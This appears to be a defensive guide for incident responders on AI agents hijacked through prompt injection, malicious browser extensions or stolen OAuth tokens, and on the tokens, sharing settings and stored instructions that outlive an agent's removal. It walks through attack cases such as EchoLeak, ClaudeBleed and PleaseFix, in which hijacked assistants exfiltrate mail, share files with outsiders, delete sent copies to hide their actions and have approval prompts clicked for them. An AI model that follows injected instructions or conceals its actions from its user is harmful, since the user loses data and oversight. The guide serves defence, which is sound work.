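# Incident response for compromised AI agents: how attackers keep access through connected accounts

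## What is a compromised AI agent, and what can it reach?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions in other systems for a user. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a travel plan to show how agents differ from chatbots. A chatbot can only write the plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. Office agents do similar work with mail, files, chat and code. They work in connected services, which are online services where the user already has an account, such as Gmail, Microsoft 365, Slack, GitHub or Salesforce. The company that runs the service is its provider.

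An AI agent is compromised when someone other than its user controls what it does or holds its credentials. Neither requires a flaw in the connected service, and in most of the cases below the service worked as its provider designed it. What the attacker can reach depends largely on how the agent gets access to the account, and there are two common ways.

### The browser session and the OAuth grant

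An assistant extension is a browser add-on that lets an agent read pages and act on sites where the user is signed in. Claude in Chrome, from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical one. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, it can read the open page, click, type, fill in forms and run scheduled tasks, and it has built-in knowledge of how to navigate Gmail, Google Docs, Slack and GitHub. It needs browser permissions that include one for reading the text of web pages and another, which Chrome calls "debugger", for controlling the browser.

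The extension acts through the user's existing browser logins, so it needs no password or key of its own, according to 9to5Mac. In Gmail, for instance, it works in the same session as the user. On a given site, it can therefore reach roughly whatever the user can, including settings pages, except what the extension's maker or the user's employer blocks. Anthropic, for example, lets administrators limit the extension to a list of approved sites.

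An agent can also reach an account through an OAuth grant, which lets an application act in the account without its password. Once the user or an administrator has approved the grant, the agent doesn't need the browser, so it can sort mail while the user's laptop is shut. On paper, this access is narrower than access through the browser, because a grant covers only a stated list of actions. But the integration vendor, the company that makes the agent or connector, often stores the resulting keys on its own servers, and the user's security then depends on that company's security too.

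### One grant, step by step

Take a mail assistant that reads incoming messages in Gmail and drafts replies. Google documents the sequence for an application that runs on a web server:

1. The vendor registers its application with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the application, and a client secret, which only Google and the vendor should know.
2. The user clicks a "connect" button, and the vendor's site redirects the browser to a Google address. The request includes the scopes the assistant wants, a scope being one entry in the list of things a grant allows.
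3. The user signs in with Google, so the vendor never handles the password. Google then shows a consent screen that lists the permissions, and the user agrees or refuses.
4. Google returns a short authorization code. The vendor's server exchanges it for two keys, an access token and a refresh token.
5. The assistant attaches the access token to each request it sends to Gmail. The token opens only what its scopes cover.
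6. The access token soon expires. The vendor's server presents the stored refresh token and gets a new access token, with no action by the user.

The user takes part in steps two and three, usually once. Step six can repeat for as long as the refresh token stays valid, which depends on the provider and its settings.

Everything then turns on the scopes. Google divides access to Gmail into fourteen of them, and these five matter most for a mail assistant:

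| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Send mail as the user |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail, without permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| gmail.settings.basic | See, create and change settings and filters |
| gmail.settings.sharing | Manage sensitive settings, including who can manage the mailbox |

An assistant that drafts replies needs only gmail.modify. Someone who stole its token could read the mailbox and email anyone as the user, but could not create a filter, because that requires gmail.settings.basic. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scopes that will do, but the vendor decides what to request, and a user in a hurry will often accept the list as it stands. Google reserves the last scope in the table for organisations whose administrators have authorised an application across their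 whole domain, in which case individual mailbox owners never see a consent screen.

### Hostile instructions, stolen tokens and malicious extensions

Responders need to work out early how the attacker got control, since the evidence sits in a different place each time.

The attacker may have written something for the agent to read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces the weakness to the way current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted material into one input for the model. In an example from Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, an innocent-looking to-do list contains invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them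 in the document. Anthropic screens both incoming content and each action before it runs, and reports that known attack techniques succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. In older NIST tests, which were not the same as Anthropic's, attacks designed for a 2024 model succeeded 81% of the time. NIST also found that repeated attempts helped attackers, with average success across five hijacking tasks rising from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. Attackers can easily send many emails, and at a 0.08% success rate, a thousand independent attempts would give them slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

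An attack on an AI agent can leave little evidence in the usual places. CYFIRMA's *The Trust Cascade* (2026), a threat-intelligence report, describes EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. An attacker could send a crafted email that stayed in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot about something unrelated. Copilot would then retrieve the email along with other material, follow its hidden instructions, gather sensitive content from other messages and documents, and send it out. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks that had used it. The attack required no stolen credentials, so investigators would find no unusual login. In a case like this, the evidence is in the email itself, any session history the agent keeps, and the connected service's audit log, which records who did what and when.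 The log shows the agent's actions under an identity that is authorized to use the service.

An attacker who steals an agent's tokens can get into its connected accounts without going through the model. In August 2025 an attacker used OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, to export data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker also opened a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, all of which their owners had connected to Drift. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) reports Google's estimate that more than 700 organisations were exposed.

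Sign-in monitoring is nearly useless here because no one logs in, and the second factor that protects the user's password plays no part. Each victim's records showed Drift reading Salesforce, as it did every day, and CYFIRMA judges that the anomaly stood out only to someone who could compare many customers at once. The attacker deleted the query jobs after running them, but Larsen and colleagues found the provider's logs intact, so victims could still look up which queries had run under Drift's name and from which internet addresses.

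The Drift thefts also show that a compromised agent can lead an attacker to systems outside its listed scopes. The attacker searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Companies had stored these in ordinary business records, and any one of them could give access to a system that Drift had never connected to.

The hosting company Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, which made an AI office suite, but a Vercel employee had connected a company Google Workspace account to the suite with a broad grant of access. In 2026, after a breach at Context.ai, an attacker used a stolen token to get into that account and from there into some of Vercel's internal systems, where stored customer credentials were readable. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that a security researcher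 linked the grant to a Chrome extension that was no longer in the store. One product can reach an account through both an extension and a grant, and a user who thinks of it as "the extension" may not remember the grant when responders ask.

Attackers can talk someone into issuing a token instead of stealing one. In the Salesforce campaigns that The Hacker News describes, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve an attacker-controlled application that used the name of a genuine Salesforce tool. The provider's records look much like those of a token theft, except that the application is new and the records show the date it was approved.

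Finally, attackers can collect data through the browser. In early 2026, Microsoft investigated extensions that imitated popular AI assistants. They had about 900,000 installs and were active in more than 20,000 organisations. The extensions collected the addresses of the pages people visited, including internal sites, and the text of their conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Users could decline the data collection at first, but later updates switched it back on. Some AI-driven browsers downloaded the extensions without asking the user. The connected services may have no record of anything unusual, because the data left from the user's own machine. Defenders have to look for the extensions' identifiers among installed add-ons and for regular uploads to the operators' domains. Local files are less useful because the extensions cleared their stored data after each upload.

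The extensions in Microsoft's case spied but did not send mail or change files. A malicious extension can do more if it gains control of a genuine assistant. In 2026, researchers at the browser-security firm LayerX showed that any other extension could issue commands to Claude in Chrome. They used this to share files from Google Drive, send email as the user and take code from a private GitHub repository. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that Anthropic issued a fix in May, which LayerX said it could still get around in some situations. This was a demonstration, and the article describes no real victims. It is still the worst of the cases for an investigator, because the assistant is genuine, the session is the user's own, and the attacker can tell the assistant to delete emails that would reveal the attack.

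### The stages of a response, and the meaning of persistence

Most organisations that plan for security incidents use terms from NIST. Its current guidance, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 handbook. It treats three functions, Detect, Respond and Recover, as the incident response itself and moves preparation into everyday risk management. Practitioners usually split Respond into containment and eradication, so in practice there are four stages: detection, containment, eradication and recovery.

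Detection means finding and analysing signs of an attack. Containment means preventing the incident from spreading. For the mail assistant, that would include revoking its tokens so that Google refuses them. Deleting the vendor's copy of the tokens does not revoke them. Eradication follows containment and removes whatever would let the attacker back in, which NIST calls "persistence mechanisms and entry points". Recovery restores normal operation and verifies it, and someone then declares the incident over based on criteria set in advance.

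NIST's examples of eradication are deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and repairing vulnerabilities. They fit a hijacked mail assistant badly. There may be no malware, the account belongs to an employee who still needs it, and the service has no vulnerability to repair. The attacker's remaining access might be one mail filter or shared folder, of a kind the employee could easily have set up. In Revision 3, Nelson and colleagues omit such details because they concluded that response practices change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a single fixed document. They do say that responders should look for evidence of persistence on known targets and other likely ones, and they warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely elsewhere.

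The US non-profit MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, provides the standard definition of persistence: the techniques attackers use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Most of the entries concern individual computers, such as setting a program to run when the machine starts. But MITRE counts any access, action or configuration change that preserves the attacker's foothold, and its list includes OAuth applications in online services, extra credentials added to a cloud account, and extra permissions on a mailbox.

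For AI agents, the term "persistence mechanism" has a slightly broader meaning. It covers any credential, setting or stored instruction that preserves an attacker's access or influence after the original entry point is closed. Influence can persist through agent memory, the notes an assistant saves and rereads in later sessions. A malicious note can steer what the agent does a week later, even though it gives nobody a login.

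## Why does removing the extension or assistant not end the incident?

Uninstalling a hijacked assistant stops it from doing anything further in that browser, but it doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. The results are on the connected services' servers and stay there after the assistant is removed.

Suppose a hijacked extension shares a Google Drive document with an outsider. Because the extension acts through the user's login, Google receives the request as coming from the document's owner, who is allowed to share it. Google adds the outsider's account to the list of people who may open the document and stores that list with the document. When the outsider opens the document a week later, on their own computer and under their own account, Google checks whether that account is on the list. This check doesn't involve the user's browser, password or extensions, so even if the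 user changes or removes them, the outsider keeps access until someone deletes the entry from the list.

Services keep an app's changes after the user removes it because people often switch browsers and mail apps and expect their shared folders, filters and calendar invitations to stay as they were. If Google reversed every change an app had made as soon as the user removed the app, a lot of ordinary work would disappear.

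Similarly, a security update can prevent the next hijacking, but it doesn't withdraw permissions that an attacker already obtained in users' accounts. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes software bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority that an agent has while it works, "which no patch touches".

Users may also remove the wrong thing. In several of the attacks below, a separate, malicious extension controls the assistant. Deleting only the assistant leaves that extension installed, and it may be able to control another assistant. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covers a demonstration in which one extension could take over AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Claude.

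The malicious extension may be on a different computer from the one being cleaned. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a test of Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop program. Researchers at Forever Security, a computer security vendor, used a browser extension to make the desktop program install software. They ran the test on one machine, but they believe the extension could also reach a different computer signed in to the same Claude account. If so, a responder who cleans a work laptop could miss an extension on the employee's home computer.

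### Four classes of leftovers

What remains after removal falls into four classes: credentials, settings and sharing, stored instructions, and secrets already copied. Each needs a different remedy.

An attacker can use a hijacked agent to obtain credentials that work without it. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how researchers at the AI security company used their control of a victim's mailbox to sign in to Slack as the victim. Slack emailed a confirmation code, the hijacked browser passed it on, and the researchers finished signing in on their own machine. Removing the extension would leave that Slack session open, because Slack had issued it directly to the researchers. The same applies to the OAuth tokens that the attacker stole in the Drift case. To end this access, the provider has to revoke the session or token.

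Zenity Labs used the mailbox in the same way to get into the victim's Claude account, which gave the researchers access to the victim's past chats, uploaded files, and connections to services such as Google Drive, Gmail and Calendar. Even if the victim then deleted the Chrome extension, an attacker could still reach the mailbox through the Claude account.

Settings and sharing include the Drive permission described above and the mail-forwarding rules that an attacker can add to an account. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* also reports that ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser with a built-in agent, added an attacker to a private GitHub repository, a store of source code that only invited people can open. The attacker would have the same access as any other invited colleague until someone removed them.

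Attackers can also leave instructions that an agent will follow later. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported on AgentForger, a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents that let a single phishing link create and launch a new agent inside a victim's organisation, with a real employee's access. Deleting a browser extension would not remove such an agent, so someone would have to find and delete it in the workspace. Attackers can also plant false entries in the browser history, which an agent may later treat as facts about the user.

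Removing a malicious extension stops further theft, but a password it has already sent to the attacker will keep working until the user changes it. In February 2026, LayerX identified more than 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and could steal login details and monitor email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake AI Assistants in Google Chrome Web Store Steal Passwords*, more than 260,000 people had downloaded them, and one that imitated Claude had over 50,000 downloads.

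### ClaudeBleed and the forged click

The best-documented test of a hijacked assistant exploited ClaudeBleed, LayerX's name for a flaw that let other extensions send commands to Claude in Chrome. The Claude extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking who had put the script there. LayerX wrote a small extension with no special permissions, used it to send commands through the site, and observed the effects in the connected accounts.

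In one run, Claude summarised the last five emails in the inbox, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent copy, so the user would not have found it in the Sent folder. In another, Claude opened a Drive file named "Top Secret" and shared it with an outsider. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the test extension supplied the confirmations itself. Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders, until the researchers altered what it saw on the page.

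LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the flaw and would remove the affected component in a coming release. The 6 May release kept the component but added approval prompts in a panel that the malicious extension couldn't click. LayerX's attack still worked when the user had turned on "Act without asking", which lets Claude work without approvals. LayerX also found a way to start a session that behaved the same way when the user hadn't chosen that mode. The "Top Secret" run took place on this updated version.

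Anthropic also stopped outside scripts from giving Claude arbitrary instructions and limited them to nine preset tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July the security company Manifold showed that another extension could still start those tasks by faking a click on a button. Three of the tasks involve the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. With "Act without asking" on, the chosen task ran without asking the user, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. In the default mode at the time, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7.

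The forged click gives an attacker far less than ClaudeBleed did. The attacker can't choose the words of the task, and none of the nine tasks is reported to share a file or send mail to a stranger. But according to TechRadar, the Gmail task finds promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, so a forged click could make a small, lasting change to the user's subscriptions.

Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says Anthropic's fix changed "what could be asked, but not who could ask it". Anthropic closed Manifold's report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed.

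### PleaseFix: one email and a whole Drive

ClaudeBleed needs a malicious extension on the user's machine, but an attacker using PleaseFix only needs to get the agent to read some text. PleaseFix is Zenity's name for a family of indirect prompt injection attacks. The company presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 and demonstrated them on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge.

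In a test of Claude, Zenity Labs sent the victim an email that looked like an invitation to coffee but contained hidden instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, Claude followed the instructions and ran the researchers' code in the signed-in browser. The code copied the contents of the inbox to the researchers' server. Claude then delivered the summary, so the victim had no reason to suspect anything. In a further test, the code went through Google Drive and made the attacker's account an editor of every file. Zenity Labs points out that this access "survives password changes, session revocations, and even 2FA resets" (2FA is two-factor authentication).

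Zenity advertises the attacks as needing "zero human intervention", which is too strong for the Drive test. When Claude was set to ask before acting, the victim had to approve a plan that named Drive as well as email. An attentive user might have wondered why summarizing emails required Drive, but the researchers had worded the plan to look reasonable, and many people would have approved it anyway. Running code in the open mailbox required no such approval in either mode.

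Among the other browsers, Comet gave the researchers the victim's entire 1Password vault and locked the owner out. A user who deleted Comet would still have to recover the vault and change every password in it. Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account, and Gemini deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Neither action gives an attacker continued access, but removing the agent doesn't repair the damage.

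### Which flaws have the vendors fixed?

CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors issued fixes for PleaseFix while others argued that the behaviour was intended. Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as "informative", a label for reports that don't describe a flaw the company thinks it must fix, and rejected the second as ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described both the Claude and Atlas attacks as unpatched in August.

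| Finding | What it left or could leave behind | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBleed | A Drive file open to an outsider | Partial fix on 6 May 2026, which LayerX got past |
| Forged click on Claude in Chrome | Cancelled mail subscriptions | No patch as of 14 July 2026 |
| PleaseFix on Claude in Chrome | An outside editor on every Drive file; attacker's sessions in Slack, X and Claude | Unpatched in August 2026 |
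| PleaseFix on ChatGPT Atlas | An outsider in a private GitHub repository | OpenAI has retired Atlas |
| PleaseFix on Comet | Attacker's control of a password vault | Perplexity blocked access to local files; Zenity bypassed the block twice |
| AgentForger | A rogue agent in a company's ChatGPT workspace | OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June 2026 |
| Claude Dispatch | Software installed on the user's computer | Still exploitable in early November 2026; Anthropic told researchers it would retire Dispatch |

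Shutting down a product does not by itself undo the changes it made in connected accounts. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* gave the shutdown date of OpenAI's Atlas browser as 9 August, days after Zenity's presentation. Attackers can't hijack Atlas once it stops running, but an outsider it had added to a repository would still be a member. Some data may also remain on the user's computer. In *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, OpenAI warns former users not to assume that uninstalling the browser deletes its stored data.

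After the PleaseFix presentation, Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available on all paid plans on 26 August and added a classifier, a separate program that blocks actions that don't match what the user asked for. By default, Claude now takes actions that pass this check without asking for approval, though users can switch back to approving them by hand. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic reports tests with stronger attacks from professional testers. Without added safeguards, hostile content that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. With the safeguards on, no attack succeeded against that model and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

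These are good results for attacks like the coffee invitation, but they are less informative about ClaudeBleed and the forged click. In those two attacks, the malicious extension supplies the request, so a classifier that checks for mismatches between request and action may find none. Anthropic doesn't discuss Zenity's findings, ClaudeBleed or the forged click in the announcement.

### Tests and real attacks

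LayerX and Zenity sell protection against the kinds of attack they demonstrated, and they chose the accounts, settings and attack wording. Their results show that these attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against ordinary users.

Some support comes from people with other interests. The Hacker News unpacked the July version of Claude's extension and found both flaws that Manifold had described. OpenAI tested its own product, Atlas, by having an automated attacker plant an email in a user's inbox. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that the agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained Atlas against such attacks, but said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

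The evidence that a hijacked agent can change sharing settings or store instructions for an attacker comes from tests. Neither LayerX nor Zenity Labs reports a real attack in which a hijacked agent itself planted a lasting change in a connected service, and Forever Security reports no real attacks through Dispatch. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* also says the research didn't confirm widespread exploitation. In the real cases described so far, attackers used stolen tokens in the Drift and Vercel breaches, and malicious extensions collected data from people who took them for genuine assistants. These cases support the warnings about credentials and copied secrets.

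The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance because defenders often have nothing obviously malicious to detect, as CyberScoop notes. A victim who found an unfamiliar editor on a Drive file might well assume a careless colleague had added them.

A file permission granted through an assistant remains after the assistant is uninstalled, even if an attacker caused the assistant to grant it. Anyone can check that permissions persist, without staging an attack, by sharing a harmless file with a colleague through an assistant, uninstalling the assistant, and asking the colleague to open the file. The success rate of hijackings affects how many incidents an organisation will have, but not whether removing the assistant ends them.

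### When removal is enough

Removal can end an incident if the agent could only read and no token or secret left the device. For example, a hostile email might make a mail assistant give its user a false summary. If the assistant runs on the user's own computer, holds only the read-only Gmail scope and can't send anything out, it can't have created a filter or shared a file, so there is nothing in the account to reverse. The user only has to delete the assistant, revoke its grant and correct any decision based on the false summary.

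Removing the extension may also be enough after Manifold's forged click. If Claude was in the mode that asks for approval first and the user never approved the task, Claude read nothing, and its part of the incident ends when the extension that faked the click is removed. The responder still has to check what the extension itself collected.

Few agents are this limited. A responder can't classify an assistant extension as read-only because the user only asked it for summaries. Approval prompts don't justify that classification either, since the malicious extension gave some approvals itself in both LayerX's and Forever Security's tests.

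Read access to a mailbox can also let an attacker into other accounts. Zenity's researchers got into Slack and X by reading confirmation codes as they arrived, without changing any Gmail settings. If mail left the device during the compromise, responders have to check the other services that send sign-in codes or password resets to that address.

University of Washington researchers tested several browsers with built-in agents and found that the least risky, Firefox AI Mode, was also the least capable. They saw no clear way to fix the problems in the others without giving up what the agents can do. Users generally install an agent to send mail, edit files and change settings for them. In those cases, a responder has to check the connected accounts before closing the incident.

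## Which credentials keep working after the agent is removed?

Responders usually deal with credentials first, because anyone who still holds a working one can keep reading mail or exporting records during the investigation. If the agent had an OAuth grant, the refresh token is the credential most likely to keep working after the agent is removed.

When the mail assistant's vendor presents the refresh token, it also sends the application's client ID and client secret. Google checks them against its record of the grant and, if nobody has revoked the grant, issues a new access token. Google can't tell whether the user still has the assistant installed, and it can't easily distinguish the vendor from someone who has copied the vendor's files.

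A thief who steals a refresh token can't use it without the client secret. But vendors keep both on their own systems, and someone who breaks in may find them together. An access token needs no secret, so a thief can use it until it expires.

Most Microsoft refresh tokens last 90 days, and Microsoft issues a new one each time an application uses the old one. An attacker who uses a stolen token every few weeks may therefore never reach the limit. Microsoft doesn't revoke the old token when it issues the new one, so the vendor's routine refreshes won't lock the attacker out.

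### Why a password change may leave the token working

Refreshing a token doesn't involve the user's password, so changing the password revokes the token only if the provider has chosen that policy, and providers' policies differ.

Whether a Google OAuth token survives a password change depends on its scopes. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing the password revokes the access and refresh tokens of applications that use mail scopes. A token that covers only the calendar stays valid, as the integration company Nylas explains in *Why do Google accounts with calendar scopes aren't turning invalid*. By the same rule, a new password would cut off the mail assistant but not an assistant that reads only Drive. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) describes OAuth tokens in general as surviving password changes, but this does not hold for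 tokens with Gmail scopes.

Google makes some exceptions even for mail. Programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, keep their access. If the user changes the password on an Android device, the token that syncs that device keeps working. A mail program with an open connection can stay connected until its access token expires, usually within an hour. If an administrator's script sets the same password again, Google may not count that as a change.

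Microsoft distinguishes between public clients, such as an app on a phone, and confidential clients, which run on a server and can keep a secret. An agent that a vendor hosts is normally a confidential client. When users change their own passwords, Microsoft revokes the tokens they obtained by signing in with the password, except those held by confidential clients. Confidential clients' tokens also remain valid if an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, but Microsoft revokes them if the administrator resets it in the Entra admin center or the Microsoft 365 admin center.

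Few people will remember this in the middle of an incident, so it is simpler to revoke all the user's refresh tokens, which works for both public and confidential clients. For guest accounts, the guest's home organisation has to revoke the tokens, because the organisation that invited the guest can't.

When a user resets a password at Auth0, which supplies sign-in systems to other developers, the user's sessions end but refresh tokens remain valid, according to Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens when a User Changes or Reset Password*. Developers who want the tokens revoked have to program that themselves. Tokens from the file-storage company Box also keep working after a password change if the customer requires single sign-on, where employees reach many services through one company login. Box doesn't know the state of a password that another system manages, so its tokens work until someone revokes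 them or makes the user inactive.

### What ends a token at each provider

The table covers five providers that office agents commonly connect to. "No stated effect" means that the provider's token rules don't list the event as one that ends a token, so a responder should assume the token still works.

| Provider | Lifetime | Password change | Signing out | Suspending the user | Revoking the grant |
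|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Access token usually one hour; refresh token until six months without use | Ends tokens with mail scopes, with exceptions; others continue | No stated effect | No stated effect | Ends access, though some tokens need an administrator to remove the application |
| Microsoft | Refresh token 90 days, renewed on use; 24 hours for single-page web apps | Confidential client's token survives the user's own change | Confidential client's token survives | Responders block sign-in and revoke refresh tokens as well | Revoking all the user's refresh tokens ends them |
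| Slack | No expiry by default; 12 hours if the app rotates its tokens | No stated effect | No stated effect | Ends the member's own tokens; bots continue | Uninstalling the app ends all its tokens |
| GitHub | OAuth app token until a year without use; GitHub App user token eight hours, with a six-month refresh token | No stated effect | No stated effect | No stated effect, but owners of some enterprises can revoke in bulk | Ends all the app's tokens for that user |
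| Salesforce | Refresh token until someone revokes it, by default | No stated effect | Ends the token if the app revokes it at logout | No stated effect | Ends the refresh token and its access tokens |

The six-month figure for Google comes from Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a developer's guide to Google's token errors. The guide also gives a seven-day limit for tokens issued to applications still in testing. A vendor or thief who refreshes a token regularly never reaches the six-month limit.

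According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, an access token never expires unless the developer has switched on rotation, so a forgotten Slack agent can keep its access for years. Once rotation is on, revoking a single token leaves the app installed and able to receive new ones, so responders who want the app gone should uninstall it. Slack revokes a member's API tokens when an administrator deactivates the account, but bot users keep running. Slack's *Tokens* explains that bot tokens belong to the app, so that it can stay installed after the person who installed it leaves. This keeps a company's helpdesk bot running when someone resigns, but it also means that responders can't remove an agent by deactivating the account of the employee who set it up.

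GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists the ways a token can end, and a password change isn't among them. Users can withdraw an application's authorisation in their account settings, which ends all its tokens for that user. Since June 2026, owners of an enterprise account have also been able to cut off one user's credentials at once (GitHub, 2026). Depending on the account type, they can either delete the user's tokens and keys or only withdraw their single sign-on authorisation. GitHub warns that credentials that have only lost this authorisation still work in organisations that don't enforce single sign-on. It also warns that cutting off every user's credentials could break automations and take months of work to repair.

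Salesforce's default is the least helpful to a victim. According to an older edition of its developer guide, a refresh token stays valid until a user or administrator revokes it. Administrators can do that on the user's detail page or, according to Salesforce, on a setup page that lists connected app use. Salesforce has tightened its rules for partners since the Drift incident. According to its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, partner applications with more than two customers had until 11 May 2026 to adopt several protections, including a 30-day limit on idle refresh tokens. Each use restarts the 30 days, so this limit mainly helps with forgotten grants. The customer-support company Zendesk is also moving to tokens that expire, but has extended its deadline for developers to 1 April 2027.

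### Secrets and permissions that belong to an application

An application can also have its own credentials. In Microsoft Entra, the sign-in system behind Microsoft 365, each application has a registration that records what it is and how it proves its identity, usually with a client secret or a certificate. One registration can hold several of these so that developers can replace an old one without an interruption. An attacker who controls an account that can edit the registration can add their own secret. The application keeps working with its original secret, so nobody notices a fault.

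Changing the employee's password or deleting their account doesn't remove a secret that the attacker added to the application's registration. A responder deletes any secret on the registration that the application's owner doesn't recognise. The audit log shows who added each secret and when. If the attacker could also read the original secret, the owner has to replace that too.

The attacker's access depends on the application's permissions. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which let an application act for a signed-in user, from application permissions, which an administrator gives to the application itself. An agent with an application permission to read mail can by default read every mailbox in the organisation, even when nobody is signed in. Suspending the employee who requested the agent does not end this access. An administrator has to withdraw the permission or disable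 the application across the organisation.

Other providers have equivalents. Google's administrators can authorise an application for a whole domain, and Slack has bot tokens. On GitHub, an application that an organisation has installed gets installation tokens, which expire after an hour, but the application can keep requesting new ones for as long as it stays installed. GitHub's bulk actions for security incidents don't cover installation tokens or deploy keys. A deploy key gives access to a single repository and belongs to that repository, so an enterprise owner could delete every user's tokens and still leave the key working. Repository administrators can find and delete deploy keys in the repository's security settings.

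### App passwords, API keys and session cookies

An app password is a long code that a user creates to let an older program, often a mail client, into an account that has two-factor authentication. The program signs in with this code alone, without the second factor. Google states that its policy of revoking mail tokens when a password changes doesn't affect app passwords. That statement covers only this policy, so it doesn't show that app passwords always survive a password change. Responders should check the account's list of app passwords and delete any that the user doesn't recognise or no longer needs.

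API keys serve programs in much the same way, and many have no expiry date. Replacing a key, known as rotation, requires someone to create a new key, switch every program that used the old one, and then delete the old one. This can be slow because several programs written by different people may use the same key.

Users create GitHub personal access tokens for their own scripts, but a person may also have created one for an agent, or an attacker may have created one during the incident. Organisation owners can revoke tokens of the newer, fine-grained type, but any SSH key created with such a token keeps working. SSH keys are a separate way of signing in to copy and change code, so responders have to look for these keys as well. GitHub lets anyone who has the text of a leaked token submit it for revocation, without signing in or owning it, so investigators who find a token in a stolen file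 can disable it without waiting for its owner.

Session cookies keep a user signed in to a site, and an assistant extension relies on them. Someone who copies one can often continue the session on another computer. The cookies can last for weeks or months, according to a Microsoft guide that mbgsec (2025) reproduces. The browser-security company Push Security (2026) says a stolen session can in practice stay usable for up to 90 days, and sometimes longer.

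A password change doesn't reliably end these sessions. If a user signed in to Microsoft without a password, for example, the session cookie stays valid after every kind of password change or reset Microsoft lists. Signing out everywhere ends the cookie but can leave OAuth tokens valid. A responder therefore has to end the sessions and revoke the tokens in each service where the agent worked.

### Revoking a token, and the time it has left

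RFC 7009, a 2013 internet specification, defines a standard way for an application to ask a provider to revoke a token. The application sends the token to a dedicated address, normally with its own client credentials, and the provider invalidates it. Users generally can't do this because they never see the token. They can instead remove the application in their account settings, and administrators can remove it for a whole organisation. In Google Workspace, the list of applications is under Security > Access and Data Control > API Controls.

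The effect of a revocation request depends on which token the application sends. The specification recommends that a provider revoking a refresh token also end the access tokens from the same grant, but it doesn't require the reverse. According to Salesforce's *Revoking OAuth Tokens*, revoking a refresh token also ends its access tokens, but revoking an access token leaves the refresh token working. If a responder on Salesforce revokes only the access token, the attacker can use the refresh token to get another. At the fitness company MyFitnessPal, revoking either token ends the other as well, according to its partner guide, *Revoking Tokens*.

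After revoking a token, it is safer to make a harmless request with it and confirm that the provider refuses it. Slack provides the `auth.test` method for this. A success message from the revocation request doesn't prove that the attacker has lost access, because under RFC 7009 providers also report success when they receive a token that is already invalid. Someone who pastes the wrong string may therefore get the same reply.

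An access token that the provider has already issued may keep working even after a correct revocation. Some services look up each token in a central record and can refuse it immediately. Others use signed tokens that contain their own expiry time, and the mail or file service checks the signature and the time without checking the sign-in system for later changes. According to the Microsoft guide that mbgsec copied, access tokens can be revoked only if the application has adopted Continuous Access Evaluation, which lets the sign-in system notify the application of a change before the token expires. Auth0 describes the same delay for devices that sign in through its system, which can continue after revocation until their current access token expires and they try to get another.

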